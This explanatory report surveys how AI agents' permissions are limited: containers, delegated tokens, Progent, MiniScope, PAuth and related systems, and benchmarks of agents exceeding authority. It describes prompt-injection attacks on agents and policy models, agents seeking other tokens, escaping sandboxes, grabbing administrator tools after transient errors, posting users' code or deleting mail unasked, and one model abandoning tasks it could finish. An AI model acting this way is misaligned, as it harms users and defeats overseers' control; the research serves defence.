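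### Containers with limits that developers declare

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software library for restricting what an agent's code can do. The agent's developer writes a policy listing the files and network destinations the code may use, and the operating system enforces it while the code runs.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the finished version that October, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to read and write the website's files. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it has no reason to change that configuration. Without a limit, the agent might change it anyway as the quickest way to finish. With MXC, the developer can make the configuration read-only. The agent doesn't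 control the policy, so code that the model writes can't grant itself more access.

MXC can isolate an agent's work in two main ways. The first, process isolation, puts a program in a container within the user's own session. The container starts quickly, which suits coding agents that run many short commands, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has adopted this method. Security researchers at Origin, who published a guide to the source code, traced this kind of container partly to AppContainer, an older Windows feature for confining apps. A process in an AppContainer has its own identity as well as its user's, and Windows normally lets it open a file only if both identities have permission. The agent can therefore run under Dana's account without getting all the permissions in her row.

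Session isolation is more like the agent workspace. It gives the agent a different account and a separate session, with its own clipboard and input devices, so the agent can't draw a fake window on Dana's desktop or type into her programs. This suits an agent that runs for hours alongside its user. Microsoft planned to start by supporting only sessions without an interactive desktop.

Neither kind of isolation gives the agent a separate operating system, so a flaw in Windows could let it out. Microsoft cited research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and planned to add small virtual machines for riskier work. The processor's hardware helps to keep these virtual machines separate. Companies can already run an agent on a rented Windows computer in Microsoft's data centers and discard the machine if something goes wrong.

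Developers who write the policy may request too much access, as many Android developers did when they declared what their apps needed. MXC can help by generating a policy from a record of what a trusted tool accesses during a run, much as Chen and colleagues did for Windows XP programs. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, the sandbox is off during such a run, so developers shouldn't record untrusted code this way. The method also suits a compiler better than an agent, which may need different files for the next request.

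### From preview to release

In June 2026 Microsoft warned on the project's page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently." It knew of cases in which the library generated "overly permissive" policies, so Windows could enforce a looser limit than the developer intended. On Windows, developers could not yet block particular folders or restrict network access to particular hosts. Session isolation was experimental and needed a test version of Windows.

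Microsoft released version 1.0 on October 7. The personal notes report that it had removed the warning the day before, without changing any of the containers at the same time. Some of the gaps had closed since June, and by October the documentation described how Windows enforces blocked folders. Other gaps remained. On macOS, for example, MXC could not restrict connections by host name. The notes recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker. This seems sensible, because removing the warning does not commit Microsoft to fixing every way out of the containers. Origin's guide explains how the isolation works but does not test whether it holds.

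Agent makers have adopted MXC quickly. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that supported it in October, with Claude Code expected to follow. When a permission is missing, agents will be able to tell the user, ask for it where the system supports this, or choose a safe alternative. How an agent reacts to a refusal matters. For example, PocketOS's agent responded to a credential problem by searching for another token.

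Companies also need to set limits that an agent's developer can't loosen. In November, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) described MXC policies that Microsoft was introducing in Intune, its service for managing employees' computers. With these policies, a company could restrict every supported agent on its machines without relying on each developer's judgment.

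A container on Dana's laptop can't control what happens on someone else's server. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) points out that a container can stop a program from connecting to GitHub, but can't limit what a logged-in account may change there. GitHub has to set that limit itself, which requires identifying who is making the request.

### An agent's identity on another service

An agent can identify itself to an online service with its user's login, a login of its own, or a token that identifies both the user and the agent. To compare these options, suppose Dana's employer keeps its invoices in an online accounting service. Dana may read, edit and pay them, while Sam, who also works there, has no access. Dana asks an agent to find the unpaid March invoices and draft reminders. The agent gives the search to a second agent, called a sub-agent.

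When both agents use Dana's login, they send her token, and the service checks her permissions. The log shows that Dana read invoice 1041. If the sub-agent misunderstands its job and pays the invoice, the log shows that Dana paid it. Nobody can tell from the entry whether she did it herself. Canceling the token to stop the agents may also cut off her own programs. At Amazon, Kiro similarly worked with its operators' permissions.

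The agent could instead have its own account on the service, as it does in the Windows workspace. The log would then show that the agent read the invoice, and an administrator could close the agent's account without affecting Dana. But a separate account doesn't ensure that the agent stays within the rights of the person it is working for, because the service checks only what the agent may do. If Sam, who has no access to the invoices, asks the same agent for them, the service will hand them over unless the agent refuses, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The log also doesn't show whether Dana or Sam made the request.

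With delegation, the token records both Dana and the agent, along with what she has allowed it to do. One request would go like this:

1. Dana allows the agent to read March invoices and draft reminders, but not to pay anything. The service that issues tokens gives the agent one with those limits.
2. The agent asks for a token for the sub-agent that only permits reading March invoices. The issuer checks that this is no more than the agent has, and adds the sub-agent to the list of names.
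3. The sub-agent asks the accounting service for invoice 1041. The service checks that Dana may still read it and that the token covers it, then sends it.
4. The log shows that the sub-agent read the invoice on behalf of the agent, which was acting for Dana.

If the sub-agent tries to pay the invoice, the service blocks the payment, even though Dana could have made it herself. The log records which agent tried.

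| Arrangement | Log entry for reading the invoice | If the sub-agent tries to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | Dana read invoice 1041 | succeeds, and the log names Dana |
| The agent's own account | the agent read invoice 1041 | succeeds if the agent's account may pay |
| Delegation | the sub-agent read invoice 1041 for the agent, for Dana | fails, and the log names all three |

Surapani and colleagues explain that in a well-formed chain of this kind, permissions can only stay the same or shrink at each step. They also count the company that runs the agent as a link. For example, Dana's employer might forbid agents to read salary records, even on behalf of employees who may read them. The sub-agent can then do only what Dana, her employer and the agent have all allowed.

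An agent might work for Dana and Sam at once, with a token from each. If the system combined their permissions, the agent could use Dana's to answer Sam, just as Tymshare's compiler used its own permissions to write a customer's output. To prevent this, the agent has to specify whose permissions it is using for each request, and the service has to check only those.

### What the log leaves out

Windows uses different arrangements for different agents. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent runs in its user's session, and Windows can tag the processes and tokens it uses so that companies can tell its activity from the user's in logs. The tags restrict the agent only if a policy uses them. Microsoft's design gives agents in separate sessions either a local identity or one from Entra, its account service for organizations. Other services in the organization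 could recognize an Entra identity. In October 2026 Microsoft was still promising that Entra would "soon" help tell agents' activity from people's on Windows.

In Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, Futurum Group analyst Mitch Ashley said the containers were not yet a security boundary. He argued that the critical part of Microsoft's plan was which identity an agent used and what that identity could reach. His argument holds for a service that checks a narrow token, because the token's limits apply wherever the agent runs. But the identity in the log is reliable only if the agent can't get another one. An agent that escapes its container and finds Dana's own token can act as Dana, and the service will record her name.

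Even an accurate log of the whole chain doesn't show why an agent acted. If a planted instruction in one invoice leads the sub-agent to read another invoice, the log entry looks the same as it would for ordinary work. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend separately recording the source of the text that influenced each action, which is the kind of information CaMeL tracks. They want people to be able to trace an agent's actions to a person, limit them to what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three.

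Attribution also doesn't prevent damage, because it only helps afterward. If PocketOS's token had named the agent, Railway's log would have been clearer, but the agent could still have deleted the database. Preventing that requires a token with fewer permissions, which delegation allows but doesn't require. Dana can pass all her permissions to the agent, and the agent can pass them all to the sub-agent, without breaking the rule that nobody receives more permissions than the previous link in the chain had.

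## Permissions worked out from the task: Progent, MiniScope and related systems

A delegated token can limit an agent precisely, but somebody has to decide on the limits, and Dana's requests change all day. Several research groups have therefore tried to make software work out an agent's permissions from each request. Progent does this by writing rules about individual tool calls. MiniScope selects the smallest sufficient set of permissions from those that online services already offer.

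### Excess and shortfall

For a task t, let N(t) be the set of permissions the task needs and G the set the agent has. G can be wrong in two ways:

- Excess permission is G − N(t), whatever the agent has but does not need. It doesn't help with the task, but a mistake or an attacker can make use of it.
- Shortfall is N(t) − G, whatever the task needs but the agent lacks. Unless somebody grants the missing permissions, the task fails.

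*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls nearly the same two errors excessive and insufficient agency. Reducing one often increases the other. For example, an agent with no permissions has no excessive agency, but it can't do anything.

The developers of an ordinary app can list the permissions it needs (N) once, as Android developers do. A general agent's list would have to cover every request anyone might make, so it would include almost everything its user can do.

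An agent's permissions can far exceed what its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses GitHub's MCP server with a broad token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's store of code) that its user can access. Suppose, for illustration, that Dana can access 50 repositories and asks the agent to label one issue, which takes two tools, one to read the issue and one to edit it. The token covers 40 × 50 = 2,000 pairs of a tool and a repository, and 800 of those pairs can change something. The task needs only two pairs, so the other 1,998 are excess.

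Dana could make a token for just those two pairs, but it would fail on her next request:

| Dana's request | Excess with the broad token | Shortfall with a token for issues in repository A |
|---|---|---|
| Label an issue in A | 1,998 pairs | none |
| Fix a failing build in A | nearly 2,000 pairs | reading and writing A's code |
| Label an issue in B | 1,998 pairs | reading and editing B's issues |

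No fixed token suits all three requests, because one broad enough for all of them would give each more permissions than it needs. The count also doesn't measure danger, since a single pair that can delete a repository matters more than hundreds that can only read public code.

People rarely write narrow permissions, even for automated jobs that run the same steps each time. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 such jobs, called GitHub workflows, in which 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed. Companies seem to treat agents the same way. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically set up an agent with every tool its role might need, and the agent keeps them all for every task.

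### How Progent limits tool calls

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call an agent makes against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids the use of a tool and can set conditions on the call's arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets a message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

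A language model writes most of these rules. Suppose Dana asks her agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice:

1. The model sees only Dana's request and the list of tools. Its first policy allows the agent to search for Alice's email and nothing more.
2. The email asks for a summary of Dana's recent mail, posted to her on the chat service Slack. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up Dana's Slack name and sending Slack messages. These add to the agent's powers, so they need approval.
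3. The agent looks up the name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to messages addressed to Dana. This change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent refuses the call if the agent tries.

In simplified form, the policy at the end is:

```
allow search_emails    when sender = Alice and subject = "TODOs for the week"
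allow read_emails      when number = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg   when recipient = Dana
```

Progent uses a solver, rather than the model, to check whether a policy change adds permissions. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Here, it looks for a tool call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If such a call exists, the change counts as an expansion, even if it also removes other permissions. Otherwise, it counts as a narrowing. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink.

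A company or user can also write permanent rules. Progent applies those first, and the model's rules can't override them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user.

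The conditions on arguments seem to matter. An older defense also had a model choose the tools for each task, but didn't restrict how the agent used them. Agents with this defense completed fewer tasks than agents with Progent, and more attacks succeeded, because it could only remove a tool such as "send message" or allow it for any recipient.

Both results come from favorable conditions. GPT-4o is an old model that falls for many planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 percent with it, and newer models leave even fewer attacks for Progent to prevent. AgentDojo also has few tasks that require replanning, so it provides little evidence of how often Progent would interfere with them. Progent does not try to stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. If Dana asks for a hotel booking, text planted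 by a hotel might still persuade the agent to choose that hotel. The test left out two attacks of this kind.

### How MiniScope finds the smallest set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that already exist. Most large online services issue tokens to other companies' programs through a protocol called OAuth, and each service publishes a list of its permissions, called scopes, and the commands each scope allows. MiniScope arranges these scopes in a hierarchy, where one scope counts as broader than another if it allows every command the other allows.

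When Dana makes a request, the agent first submits a plan listing the commands it intends to use. MiniScope works out which scopes the plan needs and asks Dana to approve any that the agent doesn't have yet. It keeps her real tokens and gives the agent a temporary one that works only through MiniScope, which checks each call before passing it on.

Finding the smallest set is harder when several scopes allow the same command, as they do for 24 of the 37 commands in Google Calendar. Suppose a plan has two commands. Scope P allows the first command and two others, scope Q allows the second and two others, and scope R allows both and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each command separately gives P and Q, which together allow six commands, while R alone would allow four.

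MiniScope treats the choice as an optimization problem. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if MiniScope selects it and 0 otherwise, and let cost(v) be the number of commands the scope allows. MiniScope minimizes the sum of cost(v) × x(v), while requiring that at least one selected scope covers each command in the plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether this problem has a single best answer. Two different sets could tie for the lowest cost, so N(t) may not be unique.

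Counting commands also ignores how much data each scope exposes. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events allows more commands than the one for reading all events, so MiniScope ranks the public scope as broader although it covers fewer events. MiniScope could therefore expose all of Dana's events when the public ones would be enough. Linux capabilities have a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost formulas, and a better one might fix the problem in MiniScope.

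The MiniScope paper compares its system with language models given the same plans and lists of scopes and told to follow least privilege. The requests were invented, but they used the real commands of ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Leading commercial models chose the smallest sufficient set of permissions 70 to 83 percent of the time, and two open models did so 20 to 34 percent of the time. Except on Outlook, the commercial models rarely left out a permission the plan needed, so their usual error was choosing more access than necessary. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed 3 to 12 percent more commands than MiniScope's, while one open model's allowed more than twice as many when a task involved several services.

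Zhu and colleagues also used the method to compare the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connections to other services with what the advertised features needed. Six connections requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, advertised only reading mail but also requested permission to change and delete it. The companies may have corrected these requests since December 2025. Because a connection's features are fixed, somebody could have worked out the right permissions in advance.

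### Limits on values, steps and time

An OAuth scope can allow payments, but it can't specify "$100 to Bob." Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, address this with a system called PAuth. Suppose Dana asks her agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance from her bank account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. Dana signs the request, and the agent sends it to the bank and the card company.
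2. A language model at the bank translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software derives from it the one payment the bank should expect.
3. The card company reports a balance of $1,200, with a digital signature that the agent can't forge.
4. The bank calculates a quarter of that and accepts a payment of $300 to the card company. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, the bank asks Dana first.

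This works even if an attacker controls the agent completely, because the bank doesn't rely on anything the agent claims. In a test with 634 calls that departed from the user's request, PAuth caught all of them. But PAuth depends on Dana checking her request carefully before she signs it, and on the bank's model translating it correctly. The bank also sees the whole request, including parts that concern other companies.

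AgenTRIM, by Betser and colleagues, changes which tools an agent can use at each step. Before anyone uses the agent, AgenTRIM tests the agent's tools to check that they exist and work as described. It labels tools that change something as high-risk and the rest as low-risk. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it can use any low-risk tool. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it can use only the tools it proposed, and a second model judges each call. If it proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls have to wait. Because the agent's own proposal determines which high-risk tools it gets, protection against misuse of those tools depends almost entirely on the second model.

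An agent can also stop needing a permission partway through a task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. An agent needs permission to write code while it is fixing a build, but not afterwards.

Parkinson and colleagues want the agent itself to take this into account. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, the agent always has a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner has set. Borrowed permissions expire, and holding them uses up a budget. In their example, reading one repository counts as 1 unit of power and writing to it as 3. The system multiplies the total by 1.5 if the session has one of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and by 3 if it has two. It refuses any request that would add the third. An agent that has read public issues,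 which strangers can write, uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute to read the code of a public repository. Writing there can also send information out, which adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

The agent can see these prices before it chooses a tool. In a simulated build repair, an agent that read the code first and then borrowed write access for six minutes spent 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. In a simulated attack, the agent borrowed access to eight of the user's 48 private repositories before its budget ran low, and the Rule of Two stopped it from publishing anything. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it on real agents. They acknowledge that an agent might ignore the prices or leave the task unfinished to save its budget.

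### When a model decides what the agent may do

A model that writes an agent's policy can misread the user's request, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it. Either way, the agent can end up with more permissions than the task needs, and an exact check of every tool call will then enforce the wrong limits. The systems differ in what they expose to this risk:

| System | What works out the permissions | Whether an attacker's text can influence it | What decides on an increase |
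|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | a model | not the first policy, but later changes | the user, a fixed rule or automatic approval |
| MiniScope | a solver, from the agent's plan | yes, through the plan | the user |
| PAuth | a model at each service, then ordinary software | no | the user |
| AgenTRIM | the agent's proposal and a fixed rule | yes, through the proposal | a second model, for high-risk calls |
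| Elastic least privilege | the agent, within its owner's limits | yes, through its requests | fixed rules and a budget, then the owner |

One precaution is to have the model write the policy before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Progent does this for its first policy, and PAuth does it for the whole task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does the same for coding agents by setting an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before any text from the repository is available. This works fairly well against attacks. When Shi and colleagues turned off all later changes to Progent's policy, 2.5 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9 percent without Progent.

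Permissions set in advance fall short whenever the task depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. If Alice's email asks for a Slack message, a policy written before anyone opens the email can't allow that message. CaMeL's fixed plans have the same limitation.

A model can misunderstand a vague request even when attackers' text is kept away from it. If Dana types "clean up this folder," a model might write a rule that lets the agent delete any file in it. Claude Code's auto mode often misjudged requests of this kind, and a model writing a policy has to make a similar judgment before it has seen the files. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to excess permission. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the user's request is clear. Neither group's results show how well a model handles vague requests.

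Progent's solver deals with manipulation differently. It can detect any expansion of the agent's permissions, but it can't determine whether the expansion is legitimate. In Dana's example, Alice's email gives the agent a good reason to use Slack, and the planted email gives it a bad reason to forward the inbox. Both reasons arrive as text in a message, so a person or another system has to judge them.

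No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would refuse to add an attacker's address. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, approved most of the dangerous commands. The results with automatic approval are more informative, because only 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded even though nobody refused any policy changes. That was lower than the 2.5 percent with a fixed policy, probably because many of the later changes narrowed the rules.

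Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy model, including planted instructions to permit the attacker's tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly. The result is encouraging, but they tried only three methods, and tailored attacks have defeated many earlier defenses.

MiniScope uses a solver instead of a model to choose the scopes, so planted text can't make it choose a broader set than the plan requires. But the agent writes the plan, so MiniScope finds the smallest set for the plan, not for Dana's request. If a planted instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope will calculate which scope deletion requires and prompt Dana to grant it. She may notice that she never asked for anything to be deleted. If she has already granted that scope for another task, she won't get a prompt.

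AgenTRIM's judge has a less obvious weakness. It doesn't read tool results directly, but it reads a summary of the agent's progress that another model writes partly from those results. A planted instruction could reach the judge through that summary, although Betser and colleagues found few successful attacks in their tests.

A fixed outer limit written by people is a more reliable safeguard. Progent's permanent rules or the limit an owner sets under elastic least privilege can serve this purpose. The model chooses permissions for each task within that limit, so at worst it grants the agent everything the limit allows. An ordinary broad token would have granted all of that anyway. A model that sometimes grants too much can therefore still be an improvement, as long as people don't set a wider limit because they trust the model to narrow it.

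In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid writing a policy for each task because the smallest set of actions for a request is often unknown in advance. In their system, people label tools and agents by how sensitive or trustworthy they are, and general rules block dangerous routes between them. In their tests, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as without the system. General rules don't require anyone to know N(t), but they leave the agent with any excess permission that no rule covers.

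### Refusals, delays and prompts

Researchers disagree about how many legitimate tasks these systems prevent. Shi and colleagues found little or no loss in task completion with Progent. Betser and colleagues report a clear drop on AgentDojo with Progent and a large one with CaMeL, while agents with their own system, AgenTRIM, completed more tasks than unprotected agents. They took the other systems' figures from those systems' papers, so some of the difference may come from the models used. Each group also found that its own system did best, which is a reason to wait for an independent comparison.

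In PAuth's test, whether a task ran without a prompt depended on how fully the request was worded. Of 100 ordinary tasks, 71 ran without a prompt. The other 29 left something out, such as the end time of a calendar entry, or referred the agent to a file or message for the details. After the researchers filled in those details, all 100 ran without a prompt. In practice the agent would have to find the details and Dana would have to check them before signing, so some of the effort would move to the start of the task.

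Delay is a smaller problem, at least for systems that don't call another model. MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took, not counting the time users needed to answer. Tasks involving several services took about 5 seconds on average. When GPT-5 chose the scopes, the same tasks took about 20 seconds and cost an extra 6 cents each, mostly because the model had to read the full list of commands and scopes every time. PAuth's translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, and each service has to pay for its own translation.

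The number of prompts is harder to estimate because none of these figures come from people doing their own work. Only 6 percent of Progent's policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. That figure may be low partly because the researchers had allowed common read-only tools from the start, so the agent rarely needed permission to look something up.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent. MiniScope prompted the user for permission on 18 to 60 percent of them, depending on the simulated user's habits. A model playing a security-conscious user had to answer four times as many prompts when the system asked about each command separately. MiniScope needs fewer prompts because it grants a whole scope at a time, including commands the task doesn't need. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" had to answer only the first few prompts,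 because the agent then had every permission it would request.

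## How agents use their permissions and where they differ from human users

A system such as MiniScope limits what an agent can do, but within that limit the agent still chooses which permissions to use. Excess permissions would matter much less if agents reliably avoided using them. In 2026, several research groups found that all the agents they tested sometimes used more power than they needed, and many did so after a minor failure.

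### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 544 scenarios, each with a request and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools were ordinary, and three were stronger, for example because they used administrator rights, reached more data or skipped an approval step. The stronger tools always worked, while each ordinary tool returned a temporary error on the first call but would succeed on a second. The agent had five turns, and the study measured how often it used a stronger tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

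In one scenario, a user wanted to enroll a student in a biology course. An agent running Qwen3-4B, a small model, called the ordinary enrollment tool and received a message telling it to retry because the service was briefly unreachable. Instead of retrying, it called an administrator's tool that forced the enrollment through without the usual checks. The student was enrolled, so a test based only on the outcome would have counted this as a success.

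Six of the eleven models in the main test used a stronger tool too early in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Across all eleven, the rate ranged from 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B. The problem got worse after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. These agents were responding to the failure rather than to the task, since a temporary error is not evidence that a job needs administrator rights.

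In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October and found that the original measure missed many cases. It didn't count agents that tried each ordinary tool once and then used a stronger one, even though any ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The table shows their results for the five larger models, as percentages of scenarios. The last column is for agents that also received a label on each tool and an instruction to follow least privilege.

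| Model | Stronger tool before trying every ordinary one | Stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool | Finished without one, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

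Kimi K2.5 seems fairly careful by the original measure, but it used a stronger tool at some point in 87 percent of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it also rarely finished the task. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the user to finish the task some other way.

### What instructions, labels and training changed

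The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to use the weakest tool that can do the job and retry at the same level before trying a stronger one. Yang and colleagues found that this instruction helped three small models, but less so when tools failed. The follow-up found a larger benefit on some bigger models. On Qwen3.5-397B, the instruction alone raised the share of scenarios finished without a stronger tool from 18.8 to 39.5 percent.

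Parkinson and colleagues also tried labeling each tool with the kind of power it used and a cost from 1 to 10. On the same model, labels alone halved the early use of stronger tools. But in most of the cases where labels prevented early use, the agent tried the three ordinary tools, got three temporary errors and then chose a stronger tool anyway. Labels worked much better with the instruction, which tells the agent how to act on them.

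The labels in this experiment perfectly separated ordinary tools from stronger ones, which real labels might not do. On two small models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30 percent of the costs with random numbers.

General safety training did little to reduce models' early use of stronger tools, which suggests that refusing harmful requests and choosing a modest tool for a legitimate task are different skills. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's refusal rate on a standard safety test rose from zero to 79.5 percent, but its early use of stronger tools fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent. The other model also refused more harmful requests, but its use of stronger tools increased.

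Training aimed directly at tool choice did better. The main part of the reward was 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone, 0.3 for trying all of them before using a stronger one, and −1 for using a stronger one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of early use fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, with little change on tests of general ability. The training scenarios differed from the test scenarios, but in both, the tools failed once and then worked. The model may have learned partly to try again after an error, which would help less with a tool that stays broken.

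Tu and Tu later trained a small model on terminal commands and MCP tools in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). The model's rate of excess-authority errors also fell, from 4.56 to 0.79 percent, according to *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

### Estimating what a task needs

An agent might do better if it decided on its permissions before starting work. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* by giving models 120 tasks for a coding agent. For each task, the model had to list the files the agent should be able to read, write or execute.

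Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that it didn't, so more caution alone wouldn't have fixed their permission lists. Letting the models reason for longer only made each one more consistent in its own kind of mistake, either granting too much or too little.

Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then checked each item. Models that had been too strict completed up to 15.8 percent more of the sensitive tasks, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. The result matters for systems such as Progent, which rely on a model to write the rules.

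### Going beyond what the user allowed

An agent may also be technically able to do things its user has not authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of agents doing so and develops them into 286 tasks, in areas ranging from travel to healthcare. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the user's authorization.

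In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose an error in some code and consult a programmers' forum. The user hasn't asked it to post there. In a test run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix.

The sandbox didn't block unauthorized actions, because the researchers wanted to see whether agents would take them. Every task could be finished without one. The researchers ran each task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three host programs, 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the combination of model, effort and host program.

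Overall, agents took unauthorized actions at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as with high effort (19.1 percent). Completed runs included an unauthorized action 19.1 percent of the time, so finishing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6 percent). A defense against prompt injection would therefore leave many unauthorized actions unprevented.

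Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevented mistakes, because an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorized proposal, which real users do less reliably, as Windows Vista showed.

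### What the rates say about everyday use

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from situations in which agents had already gone too far. Nobody knows how common such situations are in ordinary work, so the experiment doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorized. The true rate could be much lower. But the researchers may also have missed some problems, because they counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed in advance and no run lasted more than about five minutes.

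Other benchmarks show how much the rate depends on the tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* used only scenarios in which a scripted careless agent would take more unauthorized actions than a careful one. *SNARE* (2026) generated harmless requests designed to bring out the same behavior. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) used requests that left out important details.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs in which the agent went too far |
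|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | based on documented cases | 10.5% to 26.6% |
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | harmless requests with a chance to overstep | 0.2% to 27.7% |
| *SNARE* | harmless requests designed to cause overstepping | 19.5% on average |
| *Coding Agents Are Guessing* | requests with missing details | 55.8% to 67.8% |

Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative than individual rates. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went too far in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, but in only 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, a host program that stops to ask before continuing. The model and scenarios were the same, so the host program must account for most of the difference.

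Figures from real use are hard to compare with any of these. OpenAI's 7 refusals in 10,000 Codex actions is a low rate per action, but it would be 7 per 100 tasks if each task took 100 actions. The count also leaves out any overstepping that the reviewer missed.

### How agents differ from human users

None of these experiments gave the same tasks to people, so we can't conclude that agents exceed their authority more often than employees do. The case for treating agents differently from employees depends on how agents work.

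Agents can take far more actions than people in the same time. Parkinson and colleagues ran 13,600 scenarios on hosted models in two days for about $118, or less than a cent each. Suppose a person and an agent both make one disastrous mistake in every 100,000 changes. A person who makes 100 changes a day would make such a mistake about once every 1,000 days, while an agent that makes 10,000 changes a day would make one about every ten days. The same permission is therefore riskier when given to the agent, even though both make mistakes at the same rate.

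Agents' speed also leaves people less time to step in, as PocketOS and Summer Yue both found. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue's agent had already deleted the mail when it told her, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it."

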